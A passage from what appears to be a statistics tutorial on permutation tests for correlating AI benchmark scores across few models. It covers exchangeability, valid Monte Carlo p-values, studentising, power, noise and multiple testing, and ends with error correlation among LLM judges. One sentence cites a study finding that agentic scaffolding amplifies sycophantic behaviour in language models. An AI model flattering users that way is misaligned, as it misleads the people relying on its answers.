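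Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, found the same problem in ecology, where nearby places tend to resemble each other. The Mantel test checks whether places that differ more on one variable also differ more on another, and it gets its p-value by shuffling the places. They simulated two unrelated variables, each varying smoothly across a map. At the greatest smoothness they tried, a nominal 5% test on 50 places gave false positives 25% to 40% of the time. With 200 places, the rate rose as high as 55%. The test worked well when neither variable had any spatial pattern. They add that it is also valid when only one has such a pattern, provided that both variables behave the same way all over the map.

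A researcher can sometimes make one list exchangeable by assigning its values at random. Suppose the invented group fine-tuned its eight models on different amounts of safety data, and drew lots to decide which model got which amount. Every assignment would then be equally probable, as with Fisher's random serving order. The group could test whether the amount correlates with the safety score afterwards, even if the models came from only two families. Most published correlations between benchmarks lack this random assignment, because the researchers measured both scores.

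### Random shuffles and the extra one

A computer can try all 40,320 orders of eight scores in moments, and there is then no reason to sample them. Twenty scores have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which is too many. Meyer Dwass suggested in 1957 that researchers could use a random selection of shuffles instead, which gives a Monte Carlo p-value. If $b$ of $m$ random shuffles match or beat the real correlation, the p-value is

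$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The extra 1 counts the real order. Under the null hypothesis, the real order is a random draw from the possible orders, just like each of the computer's $m$ shuffles. Its correlation is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the $m+1$ correlations, so the probability that it ranks first is $1/(m+1)$.

Many researchers instead report $b/m$, which is a reasonable estimate of the p-value from all the orders but is not itself a valid p-value. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that under the null hypothesis $b/m$ is equally likely to be 0, $1/m$, $2/m$ and so on up to 1, so it equals zero with probability $1/(m+1)$. The p-value from all the orders can never be zero, because the real order is one of them and always matches itself.

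For a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05, the error is small. With 1,000 shuffles, rejecting whenever $b/m$ is at most 0.05 gives a false positive rate of 51/1,001, or 5.1%. At a threshold of 0.001, the rate is 2/1,001, about double the intended rate. The error matters most when researchers run many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

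The p-value of 0.0002 in *RehearsalBench* could come from one matching shuffle under $(b+1)/(m+1)$ or two under $b/m$, and a reader can't tell which formula the researchers used. Some papers still use the invalid formula, $b/m$, including *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (Yu and Hutson, 2020), which aims to make permutation tests more reliable.

The rule also covers datasets simulated from a model, provided the model fully specifies the null hypothesis. Hemerik and Goeman, criticising Phipson and Smyth, point out that the two cases need different proofs. Simulated datasets are independent of the real one, but shuffled datasets reuse its scores and so depend on it. The proof for shuffles therefore treats the set of observed scores as fixed, and it holds only if the allowed shuffles form a group.

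Random shuffles can repeat, and one can even reproduce the real order, so the $(b+1)/(m+1)$ rule slightly overstates the p-value when few orders exist. Phipson and Smyth give the example of comparing two groups of five, which has 252 possible divisions. If none of 100 random shuffles gives a result at least as extreme as the real one, the rule gives 0.0099, while the exact figure is 0.0080. The test stays valid with fewer shuffles, but it has less power, meaning that it is more likely to miss a real correlation, and its p-value depends more on which shuffles happen to be drawn.

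### Outliers and scores far from a bell curve

In the earlier example of one model far ahead of seven uncorrelated ones, the textbook formula gives the Pearson correlation of 0.7 a one-sided p-value of about 0.027, which looks like reasonable evidence that safety and capability are correlated.

Under shuffling, the outlier counts as weaker evidence of a correlation. If the other seven models are evenly spread on both benchmarks, a shuffle can reach a correlation of 0.7 only when it gives the highest safety score to the most capable model, which happens one time in eight. The correlation among the other seven must also be zero or positive, which happens slightly more than half the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.065, and it mainly reflects the chance that the same model would come top on both benchmarks.

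*Testing the significance of a correlation with nonnormal data* (Bishara and Hittner, 2012) compared 12 ways of testing a correlation in two simulation studies. When samples had ten or fewer units and the scores were extremely far from normal, the permutation test often did better than the alternatives. The alternatives included several versions of the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the real units and allows the same unit to appear more than once. A comparison of eight language models with one far ahead of the rest is close to the conditions in which the permutation test often did better.

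With 20 or more units, a different method usually produced the fewest false positives and missed the fewest correlations. It replaces each score with the value that a unit of that rank would typically have in a sample from a normal distribution, then tests Pearson's correlation as usual. With eight models, the top score becomes about 1.53 and the next 0.89, however large the gap between them was. A researcher can also run a permutation test on the transformed scores, because the proof that the test is valid applies to any statistic.

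### Independence is not the same as zero correlation

The permutation test's null hypothesis is that the two scores are independent. The invented group wants to make the more specific claim that more capable models tend to be safer. Independent scores have zero correlation, but dependent scores can have zero correlation too, and the test can then reject too often or too rarely.

Suppose half of all models are exactly average on both safety and capability. The other half are one point above or below average on each, with all four combinations equally common. The correlation is zero, but the scores are dependent, because a model that isn't average on one benchmark is never average on the other.

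DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, worked out what happens to the test in such cases. They multiply the correlation by $\sqrt{n}$ so that its spread doesn't shrink as the sample grows. For uncorrelated scores in a large sample, $\sqrt{n}\,r$ then follows a bell curve around zero with variance

$$\tau^2 = \frac{E\big[(X-\mu_X)^2(Y-\mu_Y)^2\big]}{\sigma_X^2\,\sigma_Y^2}$$

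Here $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the population averages of the two scores, $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ are their variances, and $E$ means the average over the population. If the scores are independent, the numerator equals the denominator and $\tau^2$ is 1. Otherwise $\tau^2$ can be any value from zero up.

Shuffling makes the scores behave as if they were independent, so the shuffled correlations have a variance close to 1 whatever $\tau^2$ is. In the example, the numerator is 1/2 and each variance is 1/2, so $\tau^2$ is 2. The real correlation varies more from sample to sample than the shuffled ones do, because models that are extreme on both benchmarks strongly influence it, and shuffling separates their two scores. In a large sample, a nominal 5% test would reject about 17% of the time. If models that are extreme on one benchmark tend to be average on the other, $\tau^2$ is below 1 and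 the test rejects too rarely.

Rejecting independence would be correct in all these cases, because the scores are dependent. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that they are correlated, or that the correlation is positive. DiCiccio and Romano show that when $\tau^2$ is large and the true correlation is slightly positive, a researcher can often conclude that it is negative.

Their remedy is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation, which statisticians call studentising. The researcher calculates

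$$S = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,r}{\hat\tau}, \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \frac{\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2(y_i-\bar y)^2}{\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 \cdot \frac1n\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

for the real data and again for every shuffle, then finds the p-value from $S$ instead of $r$. In large samples, both the real $S$ and the shuffled ones follow a bell curve with variance 1 if the true correlation is zero, so the comparison is fair. If the scores are independent, the test remains exactly valid at any sample size, because $S$ is just another statistic.

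DiCiccio and Romano simulated 1,000 datasets for each of several distributions with zero correlation. This table gives the percentage of datasets in which a nominal 5% test rejected.

| Scores | 10 units, plain | 10 units, studentised | 50 units, plain | 50 units, studentised | 200 units, plain | 200 units, studentised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, normal | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
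| Points on a circle | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Extremes tend to coincide | 9.2 | 7.6 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 16.4 | 5.7 |
| Sum and difference of two variables with many outliers | 10.4 | 8.2 | 24.4 | 11.4 | 29.0 | 7.0 |

The plain test is less inaccurate with 10 units than with 200, but studentising also helps less. In the last row, studentising lowers the rate only from 10.4% to 8.2% with 10 units.

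They also give a real example with 19 Australian farms, about as many as there are models in a larger AI comparison. The plain test of whether the number of sheep on a farm correlates with the number of cattle gives a p-value of 0.039, and the studentised test gives 0.167. One farm has 707 cattle and 150 sheep, while most have a few thousand sheep and fewer than 250 cattle. The p-value of 0.039 is legitimate for testing whether the two numbers are independent, but it is weak evidence that they are correlated.

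Spearman's correlation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because ranks only limit the influence of extreme scores. Yu and Hutson simulated an X-shaped scatter plot, in which the two scores rise together in half the units and move in opposite directions in the other half. AI models could produce this pattern if greater capability improved safety at some developers and reduced it at others. With ten units, a nominal 5% test of Spearman's correlation rejected 9.2% of the time with plain shuffling and 5.7% with studentising. Transforming the scores to a normal distribution, as Bishara and Hittner recommend for larger samples, gave a rate of 11.7%, which rose to 15.3% with 200 units. Bishara and Hittner's advice is therefore safer for testing independence than for testing zero correlation.

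With eight models, the studentised test is not guaranteed to control the false positive rate when scores are uncorrelated but dependent. DiCiccio and Romano's proof applies only as the sample size grows without limit, and neither they nor Yu and Hutson simulated fewer than ten units. The estimate $\hat\tau^2$ is also very unstable in a sample this small. In the example with one outlier, it would be about 3, and roughly 95% of it would come from the outlier. Reporting the studentised result beside the plain one is still sensible, because a large difference between them is a sign that a few models have produced the correlation.

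Studentising doesn't fix dependence between units either. DiCiccio and Romano assume that the pairs of scores are independent draws from one distribution, and $\hat\tau$ measures only how the two scores vary together within a unit. If two of the eight models are Llamas with nearly identical scores, they still enter $\hat\tau$ as two independent models, just as they do in the plain test. Dependence across units needs a different correction, which *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) derives for a single series of measurements, to test whether each value correlates with the next. The paper also shows that plain shuffling is generally invalid in that setting, even in large samples.

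## What can the test detect with five, ten or twenty models?

If the models in the invented study are exchangeable, the permutation test is valid, and the correlations it can detect depend mainly on the number of models. With eight models, the test will miss a true correlation of 0.7 about half the time. When it does detect a weaker correlation, the observed value will usually be higher than the true one.

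### The smallest p-value a few models can give

With five models, we can count the possibilities by hand. If we list the models from most to least capable, their safety ranks can appear in 5! = 120 orders. Only 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives a Spearman correlation of 1. Four orders swap one pair of neighbours, as in 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, and give a correlation of 0.9. Three orders swap two separate pairs, as in 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, and give 0.8.

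| Spearman's correlation | Orders that give it | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1/120 = 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 5/120 = 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 8/120 = 0.067 | 0.133 |

Lane works through the 0.9 case in an online statistics lesson, *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*, and also finds it significant in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one. The invented group should use the two-sided p-value, since it would presumably also have reported a finding that more capable models are less safe. With five models, the result is then significant only if the two rankings match exactly or are exact reverses of each other. This happens by chance 1.7% of the time, so the test's actual false positive rate is 1.7% rather than the nominal 5%.

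Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways. Perfect agreement gives a one-sided p-value of 1/24, or 0.042, and a two-sided one of 0.083, so a rank correlation across four models can't be significant at 0.05 in a two-sided test. Pearson's correlation can be, if one model is far ahead of the other three on both benchmarks. Reversing the order of the scores then doesn't produce an equally strong negative correlation, and the two-sided p-value can fall to 1/24, but a claim about AI models in general shouldn't rest on such a result.

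For the same number of runs, the smallest possible p-value is larger when one of the two scores is only a label. Suppose a group trains three runs with extra safety data and three without. A shuffle can change only which three runs carry the label, and there are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways to choose them. Even if every run with the extra data is safer than every run without it, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and the two-sided p-value is 0.10. Phipson and Smyth point out that exchanging two groups of equal size leaves a two-sided statistic unchanged, so only half of the arrangements are distinct. A fourth run in each group raises the number of arrangements to 70 and lowers the smallest two-sided p-value to 2/70, or about 0.029, which makes a significant two-sided result at the 0.05 level possible.

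Tied scores also reduce the number of distinct arrangements, which raises the lowest possible p-value. If nine of ten models pass a safety test and one fails, only ten arrangements are distinct, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. Shuffling only within model families leaves fewer arrangements too.

### What more shuffles can and cannot do

A paper that reports 100,000 shuffles may seem to rest on a great deal of data. But random shuffles only estimate a fixed number, which Hemerik and Goeman define as the p-value from all the possible orders. If that number is $p$, then the estimate from $m$ shuffles has a standard error of about

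$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

Suppose the exact p-value for the eight models is 0.053. With 1,000 shuffles, the standard error is 0.007, so one run of the test might give 0.046 and another 0.060. With 100,000 shuffles, the standard error is 0.0007, and both runs will give a value very close to 0.053. Extra shuffles stop random error from moving the p-value across the 0.05 threshold, but they won't turn 0.053 into 0.01. Five models have only 120 possible orders, so 100,000 shuffles would repeat each order more than 800 times on average.

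Testing a rank correlation often doesn't require shuffling. If there are no ties, the R package that Savicky describes in *Spearman's Rank Correlation Test* contains the exact null distribution for up to 22 models or runs, which is enough for most comparisons of AI models.

### How strong the correlation has to be

This table shows the weakest correlation, positive or negative, that is significant at 0.05 in a two-sided test.

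| Units | Possible orders | Spearman's correlation | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.886 | 0.811 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.738 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 0.648 | 0.632 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.447 | 0.444 |
| 63 | 2 × 10⁸⁷ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For up to 20 units, the Spearman values come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, and the Pearson values come from the University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r*. Neither table has an entry for 63 units, so the last row uses the textbook formula, which gives 0.248. This is consistent with York's 0.255 for 60 units and Sussex's 0.25 for 62.

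The Pearson column assumes normally distributed scores. In a permutation test of Pearson's correlation, the threshold depends on the actual scores, so there is no fixed table. The threshold should be close to these values when the scores are fairly evenly spread and can be higher when one model is far ahead of the rest.

An exact calculation by computer is safer than a published table of critical values, because the tables do not always agree. For eleven units at the 1% level, York gives 0.755 and a University of Washington table gives 0.818. York's figure is more plausible because the textbook formula gives about 0.735. Ramsey (1989), in *Critical Values for Spearman's Rank Order Correlation*, complained of inaccurate tables in statistics textbooks.

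The invented group's correlation of 0.7 just misses significance on either measure, but it would have been significant with ten models. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen language models and compared eight of the resulting rankings with a measure of general capability. They found that 95% of random orderings gave a correlation between −0.52 and 0.52. One persuasion test correlated with capability at 0.50 and so just missed significance, while another reached 0.90. A correlation of 0.50 would have been significant with twenty models but far from significant with eight.

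### The chance of detecting a real correlation

The usual way to calculate a test's power, or its chance of detecting a real correlation, starts with a transformation that Fisher devised:

$$z = \frac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The sample correlation $r$ has an awkward distribution that bunches up near 1 or −1. For normally distributed scores, $z$ follows something close to a bell curve, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ whatever the true correlation is. A two-sided 5% test rejects when $z$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. To have an 80% chance of landing beyond that line, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations past it, or 2.80 in all. Writing $z_\rho$ for the transformed true correlation and solving for the number of units gives

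$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{2.80}{z_\rho}\right)^2$$

The formula gives 85 units for a true correlation of 0.3 (where $z_\rho$ is 0.310), 29 for 0.5 and, rounding up, 14 for 0.7. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) lists 85 and 28 for the first two correlations, and the online table *SSizCorr Exp* gives 84, 29 and 13 for all three. The one-unit differences come from rounding and slightly different approximations.

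The same formula, run the other way, gives the approximate chance of a significant result for a given number of models:

| Models | True correlation 0.3 | True correlation 0.5 | True correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 12% | 23% |
| 8 | 11% | 23% | 49% |
| 10 | 13% | 31% | 63% |
| 20 | 25% | 62% | 95% |

These figures are for Pearson's correlation and normally distributed scores. They are least reliable for five models. A rank test on five models would detect even less, because it reaches significance only when the two rankings agree perfectly.

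Twenty models are enough to detect a strong correlation, but most correlations between benchmarks that measure different things are probably weaker. With ten models, the test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 seven times out of eight. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, which reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models, includes a power calculation of this kind. It finds that detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models, but recommends at least 15 to 20 for future work. By the formula above, 15 to 20 models would detect a correlation of 0.5 only 48% to 62% of the time.

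Low power does most harm when researchers predict no effect and take a non-significant result as confirmation. Cohen describes a review of a psychology journal's 1984 volume that found seven articles doing this. Their tests had a median power of 0.25 to detect medium-sized effects. A confidence interval guards against this mistake by showing the range of true correlations compatible with the data. For the invented study, Fisher's transformation gives a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.94. With twenty models and the same correlation of 0.7, the interval would run from 0.37 to 0.87.

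### Why significant correlations from few models are too large

With ten models, Pearson's correlation has to reach 0.632 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.3, every significant positive result is more than twice the true value. By Fisher's approximation, those results average about 0.72. The average falls to about 0.55 with twenty models and about 0.33 with 85, where most samples give a significant result and selecting the significant ones therefore raises the average only slightly. With ten models, roughly one significant result in fifty would have the wrong sign.

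The exaggeration comes from selecting results by their significance. If every group that tested ten models published its correlation regardless of the p-value, the average would be close to 0.3. But readers mostly see the significant results. If researchers plan a follow-up study around a published correlation of 0.72, the formula above gives a sample of about 13 models. That is far too few, because the study would have less than one chance in five of detecting the true correlation of 0.3.

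An unselected correlation can also be far from the true value. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an apparent trade-off across seven models disappeared across eighteen. The seven-model correlation of −0.64 wasn't significant, since the threshold for seven models is 0.786 in absolute value, but it could easily have been reported as a main finding.

### Noisy scores weaken the correlation

So far, we have assumed that each model's score measures exactly what it is meant to measure. In practice, a score also contains chance error, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again, and a different set of questions would suit some models better than others.

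Let each observed score be a true score plus an error, and suppose the errors on the two benchmarks are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. The errors then leave the covariance of the two scores, the numerator of Pearson's correlation, unchanged on average. They do increase the spread of each score, which is in the denominator. The expected result is

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

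where $R$ is the reliability of a benchmark. Suppose the models' true scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the errors have one of five points as well. Both reliabilities are 0.5, so a true correlation of 0.7 shrinks to about 0.35. With eight models, the power falls from 49% to about 13%.

Averaging over four times as many independent answers would halve the errors' standard deviation. Reliability would rise to 0.8, the expected correlation to 0.56 and the power to about 29%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when researchers compare two models on the same questions, the randomness of the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers can help a lot. That result concerns differences between scores rather than correlations across models, but less noise in each score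 helps here too. Even with perfect measurement, eight models would give only 49% power, so raising it further would require more models.

Dementaviciute and colleagues piloted each persuasion test on five models, estimated how much scores varied between models and within them, and aimed for enough questions or conversations to bring reliability to 0.90. Eight of the nine tests had a reliability of at least 0.82. The rankings from those eight had an average correlation of only 0.25. Dividing each correlation by $\sqrt{R_xR_y}$, to estimate what it would be without noise, raised the average only to 0.29. The reliability figures make noise an unlikely explanation for the low correlations, so this is good evidence that the tests rank the models' persuasiveness differently.

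The correction is harder to trust for a single correlation from few models. It multiplies the sampling error along with the correlation, and it can produce values above 1, which Dementaviciute and colleagues had to cap. It can also lead people to conclude wrongly that a correlation which was significant despite noisy scores must be even stronger in reality. With eight models, a correlation had to exceed 0.707 to be significant, however noisy the scores were. Noise lowers correlations on average, but among the few that reach significance, the exaggeration can easily be larger than this reduction.

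### Many benchmarks on the same ten models

Suppose the invented group now has ten models, five safety benchmarks and four capability benchmarks, giving twenty pairs to correlate. If the twenty tests were independent and no pair was related, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be 64%. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. For Pearson's correlation across ten models, this raises the correlation needed for significance from 0.632 to about 0.84.

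In the persuasion study, six of the eight correlations with capability had p-values below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce an average of 0.4 such results. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/8, or about 0.006, and only the correlation of 0.90 is still significant. The next strongest, 0.65, had a p-value of 0.009. Capability almost certainly matters for some of the other persuasion tests, but it is less clear which.

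With very few models, the Bonferroni threshold can be lower than any p-value the data could give. The smallest two-sided p-value for a rank correlation across six models is 2/720, or 0.0028. The group's threshold for twenty pairs is 0.0025, so even perfect agreement between two benchmarks would not be significant. With five models, perfect agreement can be significant only if there are at most three tests.

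Too few shuffles can also limit how small the p-value gets, even with plenty of models. *permApprox* (2026) explains that random shuffles can produce only a coarse grid of p-values, which restricts what researchers can say about very small ones. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which can't pass a Bonferroni correction for more than 50 tests at the 0.05 level. More shuffles will fix this if there are enough models to allow a smaller p-value.

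Bonferroni is also too strict when the tests overlap. Two capability benchmarks may rank the ten models almost identically, so that testing both is hardly different from testing one. A method by Peter Westfall and Stanley Young takes this overlap into account by shuffling whole rows of a table. For rank correlations without ties, it works as follows:

1. Put each model's five safety scores in one row and its four capability scores in another.
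2. Shuffle the safety rows among the models, keeping the five scores in each row together.
3. Calculate all twenty correlations and record only the largest, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat this many times. A pair's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles, counting the real order as one, in which the largest correlation was at least as strong as that pair's real one.

Because the rows stay whole, shuffling preserves the correlations within the safety benchmarks and within the capability benchmarks, and breaks only the link between the two sets. If the benchmarks are near-copies, the largest of twenty correlations is hardly larger than any one of them, and the adjustment is small. In the six-model case, each pair shows perfect agreement or reversal in 2 of the 720 orders, so at most 40 orders produce a perfect correlation in at least one of the twenty pairs. The adjusted p-value for a perfect correlation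 is therefore at most 0.056, and it falls below 0.05 if several of those orders coincide.

When the correlations have different null distributions, as they will with ties or Pearson's correlation, researchers should record the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest correlation. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) describes this method for testing many variables against one.

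Dementaviciute and colleagues used the Westfall–Young method on a different question, with the eight reliable persuasion tests as the units. They grouped the tests in eighteen ways, for example by topic or by what the simulated listener stood to lose, and asked whether tests in the same group ranked the models more alike. One grouping separated four tests that score a model relative to something else from four that score it absolutely. Its p-value was 0.029, or 1/35, which is the smallest possible because there are only 35 ways to split eight tests into two fours. This grouping therefore could not have met the Bonferroni threshold for eighteen groupings, which is 0.0028.

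Their most promising grouping had an uncorrected p-value of 0.021. A Bonferroni correction for eighteen tests would have raised it to 0.38, while the less conservative Westfall–Young method raised it to 0.23. No grouping was significant after correction, and the researchers describe the patterns as indicative only.

The row shuffle simulates data in which no safety benchmark is related to any capability benchmark. If some pairs really are correlated, the adjusted p-values for the others remain trustworthy only under subset pivotality, which requires that the way the unrelated pairs vary together doesn't depend on whether the remaining pairs are related. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) shows that, under this and some further conditions, the method comes close to the best possible threshold as the number of tests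 grows. Subset pivotality is easier to defend when one capability score is tested against many safety benchmarks than when there are several of each, because with several of each, a real correlation in one pair can affect how two other pairs vary together.

If the group has one main hypothesis, it can avoid the correction by naming a single pair of benchmarks before it looks at the scores. With ten models, the correlation then has to reach 0.632 instead of 0.84 to be significant, and the group can report the other nineteen pairs as exploratory results.

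## Do correlated outputs or repeated runs break the test?

The power calculations assumed that the models are exchangeable. Scores can be exchangeable even when they are strongly correlated, so shuffling them can be valid even though language models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes. The risk is unequal dependence, where some models resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

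### A shared influence cancels out

Suppose the safety benchmark's questions turn out to be unusually hard, and every model's score falls by the same amount. Model $i$'s safety score is then

$$Y_i = S + U_i$$

where $S$ is the part that all the models share and the $U_i$ are independent draws from one distribution. If the group wrote new sets of questions many times, any two models' scores would rise and fall together, with a correlation of

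$$\frac{\text{Var}(S)}{\text{Var}(S)+\text{Var}(U)}$$

If $S$ has four times the variance of $U$, this correlation is 0.8. But it is the same for every pair of models, and each score contains the same $S$, so the scores are exchangeable.

The shared part, $S$, doesn't affect the correlation between safety and capability either. Pearson's formula subtracts the average score, and $Y_i - \bar{Y} = U_i - \bar{U}$, so $S$ cancels. Adding $S$ to every score doesn't change the ranks, so Spearman's correlation also stays the same. In the earlier example with four models, taking ten points off every safety score changes neither the correlation nor the p-value.

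Shuffling still works even when a fault affects both benchmarks. Suppose the testing software sometimes cuts answers short, which lowers every model's safety score by one fixed amount and every capability score by another. Across testing sessions, low safety scores would go with low capability scores, so the two lists of scores are not strictly independent. But within any one session, the fault only shifts each list by a constant.

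The test can mislead when a shared influence affects the models unevenly. If only five of the eight models write answers long enough to be cut short, the fault lowers both scores for those five and leaves the other three unchanged. This can produce a positive correlation that has nothing to do with safety or capability, and shuffling breaks up the group of five that produced it.

Scores with a joint normal distribution are exchangeable only if every model has the same mean and variance and every pair of models has the same correlation. The scores on at least one of the two benchmarks have to meet these conditions.

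The inequality is most extreme when the same model appears twice. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models short scenarios about cultural values. Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT had identical choice proportions on all 214 scenarios for which both gave usable answers, so the researchers count 19 distinct models.

If such a pair also had identical scores on a second benchmark, a test across all twenty models would have a false positive rate of about 6% instead of 5%, by a normal approximation that treats the other models as independent. With eight models, one duplicated pair would raise the rate to about 8%. Dropping one of the two fixes this. Near-duplicates are harder to spot, and families of them are harder to deal with.

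### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

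On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about seven percentage points higher for models from the same company and eight points higher for models with the same architecture, after adjusting for other characteristics. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more. Agreement can be hard to predict from model names. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

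Other researchers have measured shared errors in panels of "judges", which are language models that grade or label text and then vote. For each question, a judge's error is 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the errors of $k$ judges all have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between pairs, the average of their errors has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\bar\phi\big]$$

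An average over $n$ independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, which here is an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

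Some of this correlation might arise because some questions are harder than others. Kohli checked this with a restricted permutation, which divided the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators had disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors only within a group. In the shuffled data, the average correlation between judges was about 0.06, and none of 10,000 shuffles reached 0.391.

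This is strong evidence that the judges' errors are not independent within those groups. It is weaker evidence that the judges share blind spots that question difficulty doesn't explain, because three groups measure difficulty only coarsely, and a sentence pair that people agree on may still be hard for a language model.

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used 21 judges to check product descriptions. The judges came from seven "families", each of which was a single model with three different prompts. The errors of two judges correlated at 0.53 on average within a family and 0.34 across families. The 0.53 therefore describes one model tested repeatedly, not several related models, and a plot with one point per judge would show 21 points from only seven models.

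In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) formed ten judges from five open models by giving each model two styles of prompt. They also trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The two Qwen judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, versus an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second one to a panel raised the effective number of votes by only 0.11.

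| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Model family doesn't always predict which models will share errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The average between frontier models and small open ones was only 0.07. A study that mixed the two kinds could therefore have two clusters of models even if every model came from a different company.

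### Why effective votes can't replace the number of models

An effective sample size applies only to the quantity it was derived for. The value 2.18 was derived for the average of the judges' errors, so it can't replace nine in the formulas for testing a correlation. The substitution also fails arithmetically, because the standard deviation of Fisher's transformed correlation is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which has no real value when $n$ is below three.

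A shared influence pushes every score in the same direction, which makes their average less precise. It doesn't affect a correlation across models, because that depends only on how the scores differ from their average. If nine normally distributed scores all correlate equally with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of a few independent scores, but their correlation with another set of scores has exactly the same null distribution as it would if the models were independent.

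Shared errors can even make comparisons between models more precise. In the nine-judge panel, each judge's error rate came from 1,000 questions and had a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Part of that uncertainty was common to all nine, because a harder set of questions would have raised every error rate. The common part cancels when a judge is compared with the panel's average, so the uncertainty in that difference is roughly 1.1 points. Miller describes the same advantage for comparing two models on the same questions.

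The published error correlations are calculated across questions and show whether two models fail on the same ones, but the invented group needs to know whether some of its models are likely to have similar total scores on both benchmarks. A high average error correlation isn't enough to determine that, although large differences between pairs of models are a reason to look more closely.

When the dependence is unequal, a correlation does have an effective sample size, which depends on the pattern of dependence in both sets of scores. In the example of twenty models with one duplicate, it is about 18.5. This is below 19 because the duplicated model counts twice and so has too much influence on the result.

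Hossain and colleagues compared two ways of testing whether a panel of ten judges prefers one set of answers to another, using many random sets of 100 questions. Treating all 1,000 votes in a set as independent gave a significant result for 79% of the sets. Averaging the ten votes on each question first, so that the question was the unit of analysis, gave a significant result for 52%. They add that having 3.5 effective votes doesn't mean that 3.5 judges could replace all ten, and that the figure doesn't predict how accurate the majority vote will be.

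### Runs of a single recipe

The two Qwen judges that differed only in their seed shared more of their errors than different models did on average, but they are still among the safest models to shuffle. If a group trains eight models from the same recipe with independently chosen seeds, each run is an independent draw from the models that recipe could produce. The recipe's strengths and weaknesses are common to all eight runs, so they cancel, as $S$ does.

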